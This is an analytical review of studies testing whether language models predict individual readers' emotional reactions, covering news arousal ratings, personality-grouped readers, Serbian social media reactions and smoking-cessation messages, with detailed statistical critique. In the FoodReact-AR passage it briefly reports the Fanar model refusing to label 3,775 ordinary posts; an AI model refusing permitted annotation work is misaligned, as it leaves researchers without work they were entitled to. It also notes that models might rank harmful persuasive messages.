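Predicting average effects is enough for some harmful uses. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley explains that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages may still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set, and suggests that systems may also need safeguards against ranking, optimizing and targeting harmful messages. The experiments mostly measured answers to survey questions, so they show that GPT-4 can predict how messages change opinions and intentions, but they give less direct evidence about feelings.

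### Questions about invented people

Other tests measure whether a model can infer what a character in a story feels. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, generated 1,280 questions from a causal template, a diagram in which an outcome and two appraisals lead to an emotion. In one story, Amy applies to two colleges and wants to attend one of them. If that college rejects her, appraisal theory predicts frustration if she believes she can influence the decision, and disappointment if she believes it is mostly random.

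A language model wrote each story's background and two versions of each element. Each story had eight versions, which combined two outcomes with two values for each of two appraisals. For each version, the researchers hid the emotion, the outcome and each appraisal in turn and asked what was hidden, which made 32 questions per story. They used ten stories about goals and control and ten about safety and expectation, and asked each question with and without a picture of the character's face, for a total of 1,280 questions.

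The correct answer to each question was the one that most of its roughly 20 participants chose. To measure agreement between participants, the researchers checked how often each person's choice matched the majority of the others. On the text-only questions about emotions, which had four options, participants matched the majority 64% of the time for the goal stories and 69% for the safety stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 62% of the time on the goal stories, about as often as a typical participant. On some other questions, the models matched the majority more often than the participants did. When asked to infer the outcome in the safety stories, Claude matched it 89% of the time, compared with 76% for participants.

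A model can exceed human agreement in this sense without unusual insight into people. If 12 of 20 participants choose "disappointed" and eight choose "frustrated", the participants score 60%, while a model that answers "disappointed" scores 100%. A majority vote discards the eight dissenters, just as an average hides Ben. The stories also state what Amy wants and believes, which a forecaster usually doesn't know about a real reader.

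Models have also done well on emotional intelligence tests designed for people. In one item, Alex suddenly feels afraid while walking home from work, and the correct explanation is footsteps in a dark alley. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* reports that six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people. Items like the one about Alex give no information about what frightens him in particular, so they test knowledge of what usually frightens people.

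Models scored much lower on harder questions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 expert-written items in Chinese and English. Accuracy at predicting emotions ranged from 32% to 57%. Models were worse at recognizing emotions that a character was hiding than those shown openly, and in English no model got more than 38% of the hidden ones right.

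Models that accurately answered questions about people's feelings did not necessarily reply well in conversation. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages, but in pairwise comparisons of the models' replies it came last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2, which was less accurate, came first in English. In one case, a woman described cooking an anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered several solutions.

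The low accuracy figures depend on the experts' answer key. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt aggrieved, but the key gave aversion or dissatisfaction. A real junior colleague might feel any of these. Gandhi and colleagues found that the emotions their theory assigned to the safety stories matched participants' choices only 41% of the time, so an expert key can differ considerably from ordinary people's answers.

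### The words people use for their own feelings

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, tested whether models could predict the word a writer used for their own emotion, rather than a majority vote or an expert key. Their benchmark, EXPRESS, consists of Reddit posts whose writers described their emotions with 251 different words in all. The researchers also broke the predicted and actual words down into eight basic emotions to distinguish predictions that were close from those that were far off. Widely used models had difficulty matching the writers' words and sometimes missed contextual cues that had shaped a writer's choice.

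EXPRESS is closer to individual prediction than the other tests because each answer comes from one person instead of an average. However, it covers writers' feelings instead of readers', and it is hard partly because two people may describe the same feeling with different words, such as "annoyed" and "irritated". Readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study also found a similar task hard, so models' difficulty with EXPRESS does not by itself show that they are worse than human readers.

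## Two datasets of readers' own feelings about news and stories

Testing individual prediction requires each reader's own answers. Two recent datasets, iNews and Persona-E², keep these answers and include descriptions of the readers. iNews has 291 readers, but only about five rated each post. In Persona-E², 36 readers each labeled all 3,111 texts.

### News posts and 291 British readers

Hu and Collier used 2,899 Facebook posts by major UK news outlets from April 2024 (before the general election campaign), June (during the campaign) and July (before the Paris Olympics). Participants saw a screenshot of each post with its headline, picture and outlet, but not the comments. Each participant rated about 50 posts in random order for valence, arousal and dominance.

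Before they began, participants completed a survey that recorded 47 facts about each of them. These cover age, gender, education, income, politics, news habits, trust in particular outlets and the Big Five personality traits. They also include results from a short test of whether a person resists tempting wrong answers, and from questionnaires about how strongly they react emotionally and how often they feel good or bad.

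### What explains a reader's arousal

Hu and Collier then measured how much of the variance in arousal ratings they could explain with different information.

| Information used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| The post | 13.1% |
| The post and the 47 facts about the reader | 28.3% |
| The post and the reader's identity | 31.7% |
| The post, the reader's identity and the 47 facts | 37.7% |

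The post explains little about how activated readers feel, because people who read the same post barely agree. Their agreement was 0.145, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The 47 facts add 15.2 percentage points. Giving each reader a personal average instead adds 18.6 points. The survey therefore accounts for about four fifths of the stable differences between readers (15.2 ÷ 18.6 = 0.82). The true share is probably somewhat lower, because 47 irrelevant numbers would match about a sixth of the differences among 291 people by chance (47 ÷ 290).

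The extra six points in the last row of the table are puzzling. Facts such as a person's age or personality don't change from post to post, so they should add nothing once the analysis includes the person's identity. The extra points probably come from how the statistical model estimates the shares, unless some facts, such as trust in an outlet, entered the analysis separately for each post.

A profile that explains only the person effect can't predict that one post will excite a reader more than another. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the iNews data. One reader rated arousal at 2 for a Guardian post about planning sustainable holidays and at 4 for a Daily Star post about an emotional television farewell. Another reader gave the same posts 4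 and 2. Both readers and both posts average 3, so a forecaster who knew only these averages would predict 3 every time and miss each rating by one point.

Across the whole dataset, the post and the reader's identity leave 68.3% of the variance unexplained. This remainder combines noise with the person-by-message effect, as seen in these reversed ratings. A bad mood that lasts a whole session is not part of the remainder, because it shifts all of a reader's ratings and so looks like a person effect.

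iNews has no repeat ratings, so the size of each part depends on an unknown correlation between a reader's first and second ratings of the same posts. If that correlation were 0.8, noise would make up 20% of the variance and the person-by-message effect 48%. If it were 0.5, noise would make up 50% and the person-by-message effect only 18%. Depending on the answer, individual prediction could have a great deal of room for improvement or rather little.

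### Predicting 579 ratings by 30 readers

Hu and Collier also tested whether language models could predict 579 ratings by 30 of the readers. The models received each post as text or as a screenshot, with or without the reader's profile. Without examples of the reader's past ratings, they got fewer than 40% of the ratings exactly right. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on text with the profile than without it. Exact accuracy rose to 44.4% when a model had both the profile and 32 of the reader's past ratings. Each percentage would have a margin of error of about four points if the 579 ratings were independent, but the margin is somewhat larger because they come from only 30 people.

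Past ratings reveal a reader's usual level quickly. If differences between readers make up 18.6% of the variance and everything else makes up 81.4%, the average of n past ratings captures this share of the true differences in level:

share = 0.186 ÷ (0.186 + 0.814 ÷ n)

The result is 48% for 4 ratings, 65% for 8, 79% for 16 and 88% for 32. Thirty-two ratings therefore provide most of the information a model needs about the person effect, and any large further gain would have to come from learning which posts move this particular reader. The accuracy of 44.4% doesn't show whether the model had begun to learn which posts do so.

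In the same test, 82% of predictions were within one point of the reader's answer, compared with the 44.4% reported above. Hu and Collier warn about the within-one-point measure. A guess of 4 counts as correct for answers of 3, 4 and 5, which are three of the seven possible answers and include the middle of the scale. A forecaster who always guessed 3 in the example of the two posts would be within one point every time without detecting any difference between the readers. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a post's text but no information about the reader, it was within one point for 74% of arousal ratings and 83% of dominance ratings.

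### Newer models on the same ratings

Shi and colleagues tested several newer models on the same 579 ratings and published the results in September 2026. The table shows the average error on the 7-point scale for the larger models, which were given the text of each post but no past ratings.

| Model | Arousal, post only | Arousal, with profile | Valence, post only | Valence, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
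| GPT-4o | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-4.1-Flash | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.97 | 2.29 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The profile reduced the valence error for all seven models but the arousal error for only two. One plausible reason is that much of the news concerned an election and the profile includes the reader's politics, so a model can predict that a Labour victory will please a Labour voter. But the models could also have improved in a simpler way, such as by predicting that certain kinds of people rate all news more negatively, and an average error doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

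The language models' results for arousal were weak, even though the same profile explained 15.2% of the variance in the variance analysis. This is because the statistical analysis used thousands of ratings to estimate how each fact in the profile relates to arousal, while a language model given only a profile has to guess. For example, it has to guess whether an anxious person will give news posts higher arousal ratings, and by how much.

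GPT-4o's drop in exact accuracy did not recur in the newer test, where its accuracy for arousal on text rose from 30.9% without the profile to 32.0% with it, a difference of six ratings. The original drop may have come from the wording of the prompt, the version of the model or chance, so it is weak evidence that profiles reduce accuracy.

Newer general-purpose models are only modestly better at this task. The one that best predicted arousal, GPT-5.6-sol with the screenshot and profile, was exactly right 36.8% of the time. Hu and Collier had already reached 44.4% in early 2025 by adding the reader's past ratings. The two studies may have used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that a reader's own ratings improve predictions more than a newer model does.

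Shi and colleagues also trained a small model, which got 42% to 43% of the arousal ratings exactly right, with an average error of about 0.75. To produce its training data, they had five larger models judge which of two reactions would be stronger, comparing either one reader's reactions to two posts or two readers' reactions to the same post. The researchers turned these judgments into a ranking with the Elo formula, which chess organizations use to rate players, and trained the small model to reproduce it. Because a ranking does not show where a rating of 3 ends and a rating of 4 begins, they set the cutoffs between ratings using 600 past ratings, 20 from each of the 30 test readers.

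The general-purpose models had none of those 600 ratings, so the comparison favors the small model. Part of its lead probably comes from information about how these readers use the scale. For valence, the small model's error on text was 0.94, slightly worse than GPT-5.4's 0.89.

Shi and colleagues also include a related task in their comparison, and there too past ratings helped more than a description. 100 Americans rated how harmful requests to an AI assistant were, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.233 on average when it had a profile of the rater's values, and by 0.196 when it had examples of past ratings. Judging harm differs from having a feeling, but people's habits in using a scale affect both kinds of rating.

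### Thirty-six students and 3,111 events

For Persona-E², Yang and colleagues recruited 36 Chinese readers aged 18 to 25 through university channels. The readers took a Big Five personality test and a Myers–Briggs test, a popular scheme that sorts people into 16 types. They then labeled how each text made them feel, choosing one of six emotions or "neutral". About half the texts are news items, and the rest are social media posts and accounts of everyday life, such as "Today, my best friend on Snapchat is my mum."

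A language model, Qwen3-Max, scored 76,773 candidate texts. The largest part of each score, 35%, was the model's estimate of how much reactions would vary with personality. The researchers kept the texts with high scores, and five experts checked them. The texts are therefore not typical, and readers probably disagreed about them more than they would about ordinary posts. The selection also favors texts for which a language model predicts that personality matters, whether or not it does.

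### Agreement inside and outside personality groups

Yang and colleagues sorted the readers into six groups of 3 to 11 with similar Big Five scores. For each event, they measured agreement as the share of a group that chose the group's most common label. Agreement averaged 49% to 61% inside the groups, compared with 35% to 43% outside them. They concluded that people with similar personalities react alike.

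Small groups agree more on this measure even when their members have nothing in common. A lone reader always agrees with herself, and three readers can't score below one third. The size of this effect follows roughly from the votes of all 36 readers. On average, Yang and colleagues found, an event's most common label received 47.4% of the votes, the next 23.5% and the third 14.0%. If three readers choose independently with these probabilities, all three will agree about 12% of the time, exactly two will agree 56% of the time, and all three will differ 32% of the time. Their expected agreement is:

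0.12 × 1 + 0.56 × ⅔ + 0.32 × ⅓ = 0.60

The same calculation for the other group sizes gives the last column below.

| Readers in group | Agreement in the personality group | Expected agreement in a random group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 60% |
| 4 | 58% | 57% |
| 5 | 55% | 55% |
| 6 | 55% | 53% |
| 7 | 57% | 52% |
| 11 | 49% | 50% |

Only the group of seven agreed clearly more than random readers would.

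Yang and colleagues equalized the number of readers when they measured agreement outside each group, which should have solved the problem of group size. But if they had used the same measure for three random outsiders, the result would have been about 60%, not 35%. The low figures make more sense as the share of outsiders who chose the group's most common label. Even then, the comparison is unfair, because members help decide which label is most common and outsiders do not. A random group of three would show a gap of 26 to 27 points, and a random group of eleven a gap of 8 to 9. Yang and colleagues report gaps of 26.0 and 8.3 points for groups of those sizes.

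They also repeated the analysis with different numbers of groups and found a positive gap every time. With their main grouping method, the gap grew from about 10 points with three groups to 23 with nine. They take this as a sign of robustness, but chance would also produce a gap that grows as groups shrink. Personality may well affect these readers' feelings, but the published gaps are not good evidence of it. A better test would be to shuffle the readers into random groups of the same sizes many times and check whether the personality groups agree more than the shuffled ones.

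### The 413 divisive events

To test language models, Yang and colleagues selected 413 events on which each personality group was fairly united but different groups favored different emotions. They measured a group's unity with a consensus score:

consensus = 1 − entropy ÷ log K

Entropy measures how widely the group's answers are spread, and K is the number of possible labels. The score is 1 if everyone chooses the same label and 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all K labels. Each group had to score above 0.3.

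This threshold is too low for small groups. If three readers choose three different labels out of seven, the entropy is log 3 and the score is 1 − log 3 ÷ log 7 = 0.44, so a group in complete disagreement passes. Random groups of this size would also often favor different emotions, so some of the 413 events may have been included because of chance, not personality.

### Adding traits to the prompt

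The strongest model that Yang and colleagues tested was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025 and has since replaced. For each event, it named the two most likely emotions in order. Top-one accuracy is how often its first choice was correct, and top-two accuracy is how often either choice was. Random guessing among the seven labels would give a top-one accuracy of 14% and a top-two accuracy of 29%.

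| Events and score | No traits | Big Five traits | Traits and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive events, top-one | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| Divisive events, top-two | 49% | 56% | 55% |
| 100 random events, top-one | 35% | 36% | 35% |
| 100 random events, top-two | 56% | 54% | 52% |

The top-one results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that personality information "significantly improves comprehension". GPT-5.1's percentages for news, social media and everyday life fit a test of exactly 100 items drawn from the divisive events, so its scores with traits, without them and with added reasoning differ by only two to four correct answers. On the random events, adding traits produced one more correct answer when only the first choice counted and two fewer when either choice counted.

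The rise from 49% to 56% on the divisive events is the paper's best evidence that traits help prediction. That is seven more correct answers in 100, which could easily be chance if many other answers changed in both directions. The two prompts also differed in more than the traits. The prompt without traits asked for an average person's reaction, while the one with traits told the model to decide first whether the reaction would be positive, negative or neutral, and then to pick both emotions from that category. That extra step alone could have improved the second guess. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by using the same instructions with another reader's traits.

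Results for the four smaller models were also mixed. Adding traits raised top-one accuracy from 20% to 28% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 28% for Gemma-3-12B, but lowered it slightly for Llama-3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Yang and colleagues suggest that a personality profile can overwhelm a small model, although Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B gained more in top-one accuracy than GPT-5.1 did.

The other evidence for using personality information comes from a test of explanations. The researchers told each model which emotion a reader had reported and asked it to explain why, using Big Five scores, a Myers–Briggs type or no personality information. Five reviewers chose the best of the three explanations. For GPT-5.1, they preferred the Big Five version 79% of the time for consistency with the reader's personality, 70% for plausibility and 69% for how specifically it explained the emotion. Explanations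 written without personality information were bound to do badly on consistency. More importantly, the model had been given the emotion, so even a convincing explanation doesn't show that it could have predicted it.

Appraisal theory also suggests that traits alone will help little, since Big Five scores don't include a reader's politics, favorite team or experiences. The iNews profile includes some of these facts, and it reduced valence error for every model in the table above.

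### Whether the labels belong to individuals or groups

The paper does not clearly state whose answers count as correct in GPT-5.1's test. Yang and colleagues define the "persona reader" as the response of a personality group, and they use group consensus to ensure that the labels are valid. Both choices suggest that the model had to match the most common label in a group of 3 to 11 people. If so, its accuracy of about 30% is for predicting a small group's most common label, and a reader who disagreed with the group has no effect on the score. If the labels came from individuals, even a model that always predicted the group's majority label would match only about 49% to 61% of them, which is how often members agreed with their own group.

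Small groups also make it hard to attribute a reaction to a trait. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between a group's average openness and how often its members responded neutrally where most readers felt something. With only six groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98. The most open group has just three students and is also the most conscientious and extraverted on average. Any of these traits could explain their neutral answers, as could a shared habit of choosing "neutral" when unsure. One strong correlation may also arise by chance when five traits are compared with several kinds of reaction.

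The dataset could support a much better test, because all 36 readers labeled every event. Researchers could give a model one reader's traits, past labels or both, and score its predictions against that reader's labels for other events. They would then have 36 results instead of six, although all would still come from Chinese university students.

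## Predicting 1,511 Serbians' reactions to social media posts

The largest test of individual prediction so far used likes and dislikes instead of emotion ratings. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) asked 27 language models to predict how each of 1,511 adults in Serbia would react to 56 social media posts. They released a first version at the end of March 2026, and *Scientific Reports* published the final version in September.

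### The survey and the 6.85 million predictions

A market research agency recruited the participants, aged 18 to 78, in November 2025. Participants gave basic facts about themselves, reacted to the posts, and then answered questions about their attitudes, habits and personality. The researchers wrote the posts in Serbian, in the voice of an ordinary user. Half the posts concerned news and politics and the other half entertainment and lifestyle, with 31 framed positively and 25 negatively. Participants could like or dislike a post, say they would comment on it or share it, or choose "no reaction".

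The researchers turned each participant's survey answers into three persona prompts. One gave only age, gender, education, employment and region. Another gave attitudes and tastes, such as trust in the police, views on the war in Ukraine and favorite kinds of music. The third combined everything. No model was given any of the participants' real reactions. Running 27 models on the three prompts produced 81 simulated versions of each participant and about 6.85 million predictions in total (1,511 × 81 × 56). The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and many smaller ones, and their developers have since released stronger models.

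### Why 70.7% accuracy says little

In Study 1, the models chose from the same five reactions as the participants, and their overall accuracy was 70.7%. The researchers scored each prediction as five separate yes-or-no answers, which is very lenient. For example, if a model predicts that a woman will dislike a post and she likes it, the model is wrong about "like" and "dislike". But it still scores 60% because it is right that she won't comment, share or choose "no reaction".

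The table compares the models' accuracy with that of a program that always answers "no".

| Reaction | Share of people's responses | Share of models' predictions | Models' accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 30.3% | 17.0% | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Like | 43.9% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Dislike | 19.7% | 35.5% | 61.5% | 80.3% |
| Comment | 6.8% | 11.8% | 83.2% | 93.2% |
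| Share | 2.8% | 3.8% | 93.1% | 97.2% |
| Average accuracy | | | 70.7% | 79.3% |

The models did worse than this program on all five reactions. Participants couldn't answer "no" to everything, because "no reaction" was one of the choices, but they could have answered "like" to every post. A program that always answered "like" would have scored 76.9%, slightly more than the best of the 27 models.

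Pooled over all the models, the Matthews correlations calculated from the table are roughly 0.11 for likes, 0.07 for dislikes, 0.01 for comments and −0.09 for "no reaction". When a model predicted that someone would not react, that person was more likely than average to react. The correlations are approximate because the published figures for sharing are slightly inconsistent. The models' accuracy is given as 93.1%, but it would have been 93.4% even if none of their predicted shares had matched a real one.

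Average accuracy ranged from 62.9% for GPT-4o mini to 76.3% for Grok 3 Mini Fast. Bojić and colleagues treat this 13-point gap as evidence that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the persona or the type of post. However, a model can score well by predicting few reactions, even if it captures little about the person. The ranking also changed with the task. Grok 3 Mini Fast and Llama 3.3 70B ranked first and second in Study 1, but when they had to choose between like and dislike, they were right only 56% to 57% of the time, compared with about 67% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

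### Choosing between like and dislike

Study 2 used only the cases in which a participant had liked or disliked a post and done nothing else, about 56% of the total. The four models with the highest scores in Study 1 then predicted whether the participant had liked or disliked the post. Because the researchers picked these models using the lenient score, they may have left out one that was better at this task.

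Out of every 1,000 reactions to these posts, 697 were likes and 303 were dislikes. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 484 of the likes and 186 of the dislikes, for an accuracy of 67.0%. Always answering "like" would have been right 69.7% of the time but would have missed every dislike. When GPT-5.2 predicted a dislike, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 30% for a random guess. Its Matthews correlation was 0.29, which a program that always gives the same answer could not achieve. This is much better evidence of some predictive ability than the 70.7% in Study 1.

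It is weaker evidence that the models can tell people apart. Bojić and colleagues write that the Matthews correlation "equals zero for any strategy that ignores individual-level information", but this is true only if the strategy also ignores the post. Suppose 85% of people like one half of the posts and 55% like the other half. A program that predicts "like" for the more popular half and "dislike" for the rest knows nothing about anyone. In 200 reactions, it gets 85 likes and 45 dislikes right, and its Matthews correlation is:

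(85 × 45 − 15 × 55) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 140 × 60) = 0.33

This is higher than GPT-5.2's score, so the 0.29 could come mostly from the message effect. The researchers ran the models without a persona and got about 50% accuracy, which they take to mean that the models can't predict a typical person's reaction. But accuracy is misleading here for the same reason as before, and a model with no persona may have responded as itself instead of predicting how most Serbians would react. Scoring each participant's reactions against the most common reaction to each post would have been a better check.

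### A classifier that counts words

The study's main finding is that a much simpler program, built on techniques decades older than large language models, did better than GPT-5.2. The program represents each text by its words, weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), and uses logistic regression to predict a like or dislike.

TF-IDF gives a word more weight if it appears often in one text and less if it appears in many texts. In its basic form, the weight is:

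weight = times the word appears in this text × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

In a collection of 56 posts, a word like "and" that appears in all of them gets a weight of log(56 ÷ 56) = 0. A word that appears once in a post and in only one other post gets log(56 ÷ 2) = 3.3. Each text becomes a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, that doesn't record word order.

Logistic regression multiplies each of these numbers by a coefficient learned from past reactions, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

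probability of a like = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total)

A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 0.85 gives 70%. The researchers applied TF-IDF to a short description of each participant and to each post, then joined the two resulting lists of numbers. They also gave likes and dislikes equal importance in training so that the program wouldn't predict "like" every time.

These classifiers reached a Matthews correlation of 0.36. According to *Can you out-predict the AI?*, a page on Bojić's website where visitors can try the same task, they beat GPT-5.2 by 0.064, and their probabilities were much better calibrated, meaning closer to how often people actually liked the posts. Their accuracy was 69%, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2, but always answering "like" would have matched or beaten both.

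### Whether the comparison is fair

The classifier had information that the language models lacked. The researchers divided each participant's reactions into a training set and a test set, so the classifier had already learned from other reactions by every person it was tested on. One version also received each participant's past rate of liking posts, overall and by type of content. Unless the researchers set aside the same posts for everyone, a post in one participant's test set could also appear in the training data with other people's reactions. With up to 1,511 people reacting to each of 56 posts, a classifier could then learn very precisely how popular each post was.

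Bojić and colleagues acknowledge the difference, calling the classifiers "a deliberately stronger, personalized baseline". The comparison is useful to a company that already has thousands of reactions from its users, which would do better to train a cheap classifier on them than to send persona prompts to GPT-5.2. But it doesn't fairly test what a language model can infer about a person, because GPT-5.2 was given no examples of how Serbians use the two buttons. Including the same participants' earlier reactions in the prompts would have made the comparison fairer. Hu and Collier got their best results on news posts by adding past ratings in this way. Testing the classifiers on new people and new posts would also be informative, since they would lose most of their advantage.

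In the first version of their paper, *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) take the classifier's success to suggest that the language models succeed through access to the meaning of the text instead of any special reasoning. The journal version states more firmly that the signal does not come from "any capacity for individualized behavioral simulation". This doesn't follow from the scores, because two programs can reach similar results in different ways, especially when only one of them has had training data.

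The version of the classifier that used only words adds a part that depends on the person to a part that depends on the post, so it ranks the 56 posts in the same order for everyone. It can learn that retired people like fewer posts and that posts about food are popular, but not that people who support joining the European Union like posts in favor of it. If it gives Ana a higher chance than Ben of liking a post in favor of membership, it must also give her a higher chance of liking a post against it. In terms of the equation for a rating, it can represent the message effect and the person effect but not the person-by-message effect. The version with past rates of liking can capture a little of that last effect, for example by learning that one participant dislikes political posts in particular.

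A classifier can thus predict individual reactions better than GPT-5.2 even if it has little or no ability to choose different messages for different people. Programs given participants' demographics and past liking rates, but not the posts, did worse than the language models. This also suggests that much of what is predictable about these reactions depends on the posts.

*FoodReact-AR* (2026) found a similar result for Arabic posts about food insecurity. A trained logistic regression predicted audiences' reactions better than a language model given no examples. The researchers also tested the regression on pages absent from its training data, which removes one of the advantages the Serbian classifier had. But the task was to predict the overall pattern of reactions to a post, not how an individual would react.

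### How little the personas added

More detailed personas barely improved the predictions. In Study 1, average accuracy was 69.6% with demographics alone, 71.2% with attitudes alone and 71.5% with both. In Study 2, adding attitudes to the demographics raised average accuracy across the four models from 61.5% to 62.6%, but the gain was less than 0.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

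These averages include many posts for which the added facts were irrelevant, such as a taste for classical music when the post is about elections. The researchers could also compare accuracy on the same posts with and without relevant survey answers, because they split the participants into two groups and asked each about the topics of a different half of the posts. In Study 2, accuracy for political posts was 61.9% when the survey had covered the topic and 58.7% when it had not. For entertainment posts, the figures were 64.4% and 63.1%.

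The 3.2-point gain for politics is the study's best evidence that models can use a person's views to predict that person's reaction to a particular post. It may understate what they can do, because half of the predictions came from prompts that gave only demographics, without the relevant answer. But the gain is small for such favorable conditions, and there was no gain for political posts in Study 1.

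Da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*. They had models judge photographs of city scenes while playing people of different genders, incomes, politics and personalities. Models with no persona sometimes matched people's judgments at least as well as models with one. Language may also have made prediction harder in Serbia, since *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026) reports that persona prompting works less well for people who don't communicate in English.

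### Positive and negative posts

The framing of a post affected accuracy far more than the persona did. In Study 2, the models correctly predicted 67.9% of reactions to positively framed posts and 54.8% of reactions to negatively framed ones. In Study 1, the figures were closer, at 73.1% and 68.5%.

Bojić and colleagues suggest that the models may have predicted reactions to positive posts more accurately because they saw more positive text in training, or because people agree more about positive posts. The models may also have often guessed the reaction from a post's tone. For example, a model may predict a dislike for a complaint about hospital waiting times, while many readers press "like" because they are fed up with waiting too. Suppose people like 80% of positive posts and 55% of negative ones. A model that always predicts a like for positive posts and a dislike for negative ones would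 be right 80% of the time on positive posts and 45% on negative ones. The accuracy figures alone can't separate these explanations because they don't account for how often people liked each kind of post.

*FoodReact-AR* gives clearer evidence that a model can take posts too literally. Its researchers sorted posts by the reactions they had received, using the category "dismissal" for posts that readers had laughed off with "Haha" reactions. Fanar, an Arabic language model, labeled 6,225 posts, of which about 1,830 belonged to this category. It identified about 63 of these and classed most of the others as drawing mixed feelings or solidarity. It refused to label another 3,775 posts, refusing most often when a post had drawn grief.

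Such errors matter to anyone who uses a model to check a message before sending it. A health agency, for example, mainly wants to know whether a warning will provoke ridicule or anger, and the models in both studies predicted those reactions worst.

### How far a like stands for a feeling

The Serbian participants said in a survey what they would do with posts by invented authors. With no friends or audience to impress, they lacked some of the social motives that make real likes hard to interpret. But the survey measured intentions, and people may react differently when scrolling through a real feed.

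Even a sincere like mainly expresses approval, and people can approve of a post that makes them feel bad. A reader who likes a furious post about corruption may be as furious as its author, and would then report an unpleasant feeling on a valence scale. A model that correctly predicted the like but inferred pleasure from it would be wrong about the emotion. Approval and pleasure probably go together more often for posts about hobbies or food. Likes and dislikes also don't show arousal, so a dislike could mean boredom, disgust or rage.

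Study 2 also left out everyone who had no reaction to a post, along with those who commented or shared, so the correlation of 0.29 applies only to people who reacted. Many of the excluded participants may have had a mild feeling that they didn't think worth a click. Someone sending a message to a stranger would first have to predict whether that person would react at all, and in Study 1 the models' predictions of silence were worse than chance.

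## Predicting which anti-smoking messages a smoker will find helpful

An app that helps people quit smoking may hold more than a hundred messages but send only one or two a day. In February 2026, researchers tested whether language models could predict how helpful each smoker would find each message, so that an app could choose the most suitable ones. Unlike the Serbian study, this one gave the models some of each person's earlier answers. Few uses of individual prediction are as clearly beneficial, but a company that sells cigarettes or vapes could copy the method by collecting ratings of its advertisements.

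### The smokers and the messages

The ratings came from an experiment by Hamoud, Devkota and colleagues (2025), reported in *Smoking cessation message testing to inform app-based interventions for young adults*. They recruited 301 Americans aged 18 to 30 who smoked and were trying to quit or planned to within a month. Each person rated 10 messages drawn at random from a set of 124, so each message received about 24 ratings. Roughly half the messages suggested distractions from the urge to smoke, and the others encouraged smokers to notice the urge and let it pass.

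Participants rated each message from 1 to 5 on its content, meaning its words and meaning (average 3.90), how much it would help them cope with an urge to smoke (3.61), and how much it would help them quit or cut down (3.62). These ratings are judgments about the message rather than feelings, and a smoker may well find a frightening message helpful.

### From a profile to past ratings

The researchers compared three kinds of predictor:

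- Two conventional classifiers learned from the training ratings how participants' characteristics relate to their answers. They were exactly right 30% to 38% of the time.
- Language models received a profile of the smoker with up to 23 facts, such as age, smoking history and motivation to quit. Some prompts added examples of other people's ratings. The best accuracies were 39% for content, 34% for coping and 33% for quitting.
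- Digital twins were the same language models with the profile and up to seven of the smoker's own past ratings. The best reached 49%, 45% and 49%. Some versions also received a classifier's prediction as a hint.

The test used three messages per person whose ratings the predictors had not been given. The five language models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five have since been followed by stronger models. The table shows results for Grok 4 Fast, which was usually the most accurate twin. Three-category accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it falls in the same group as the person's answer: low (1 or 2), neutral (3) or high (4 or 5).

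| Question | Information | Exact accuracy | Three-category accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Profile only | 37% | 68% | 0.03 |
| Content | Profile and past ratings | 48% | 71% | 0.23 |
| Coping | Profile only | 32% | 52% | 0.03 |
| Coping | Profile and past ratings | 44% | 66% | 0.23 |
| Quitting | Profile only | 28% | 46% | 0.05 |
| Quitting | Profile and past ratings | 44% | 67% | 0.23 |

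Judging by kappa, the profile alone was almost useless for prediction, while past ratings gave modest predictive ability. With past ratings, kappa was reliably above zero for all 15 combinations of twin and question, compared with only one of the 15 without them. The published margins of error for accuracy are about five percentage points either way, which fits a test of roughly 300 ratings, although three messages for each of 301 people would make 903.

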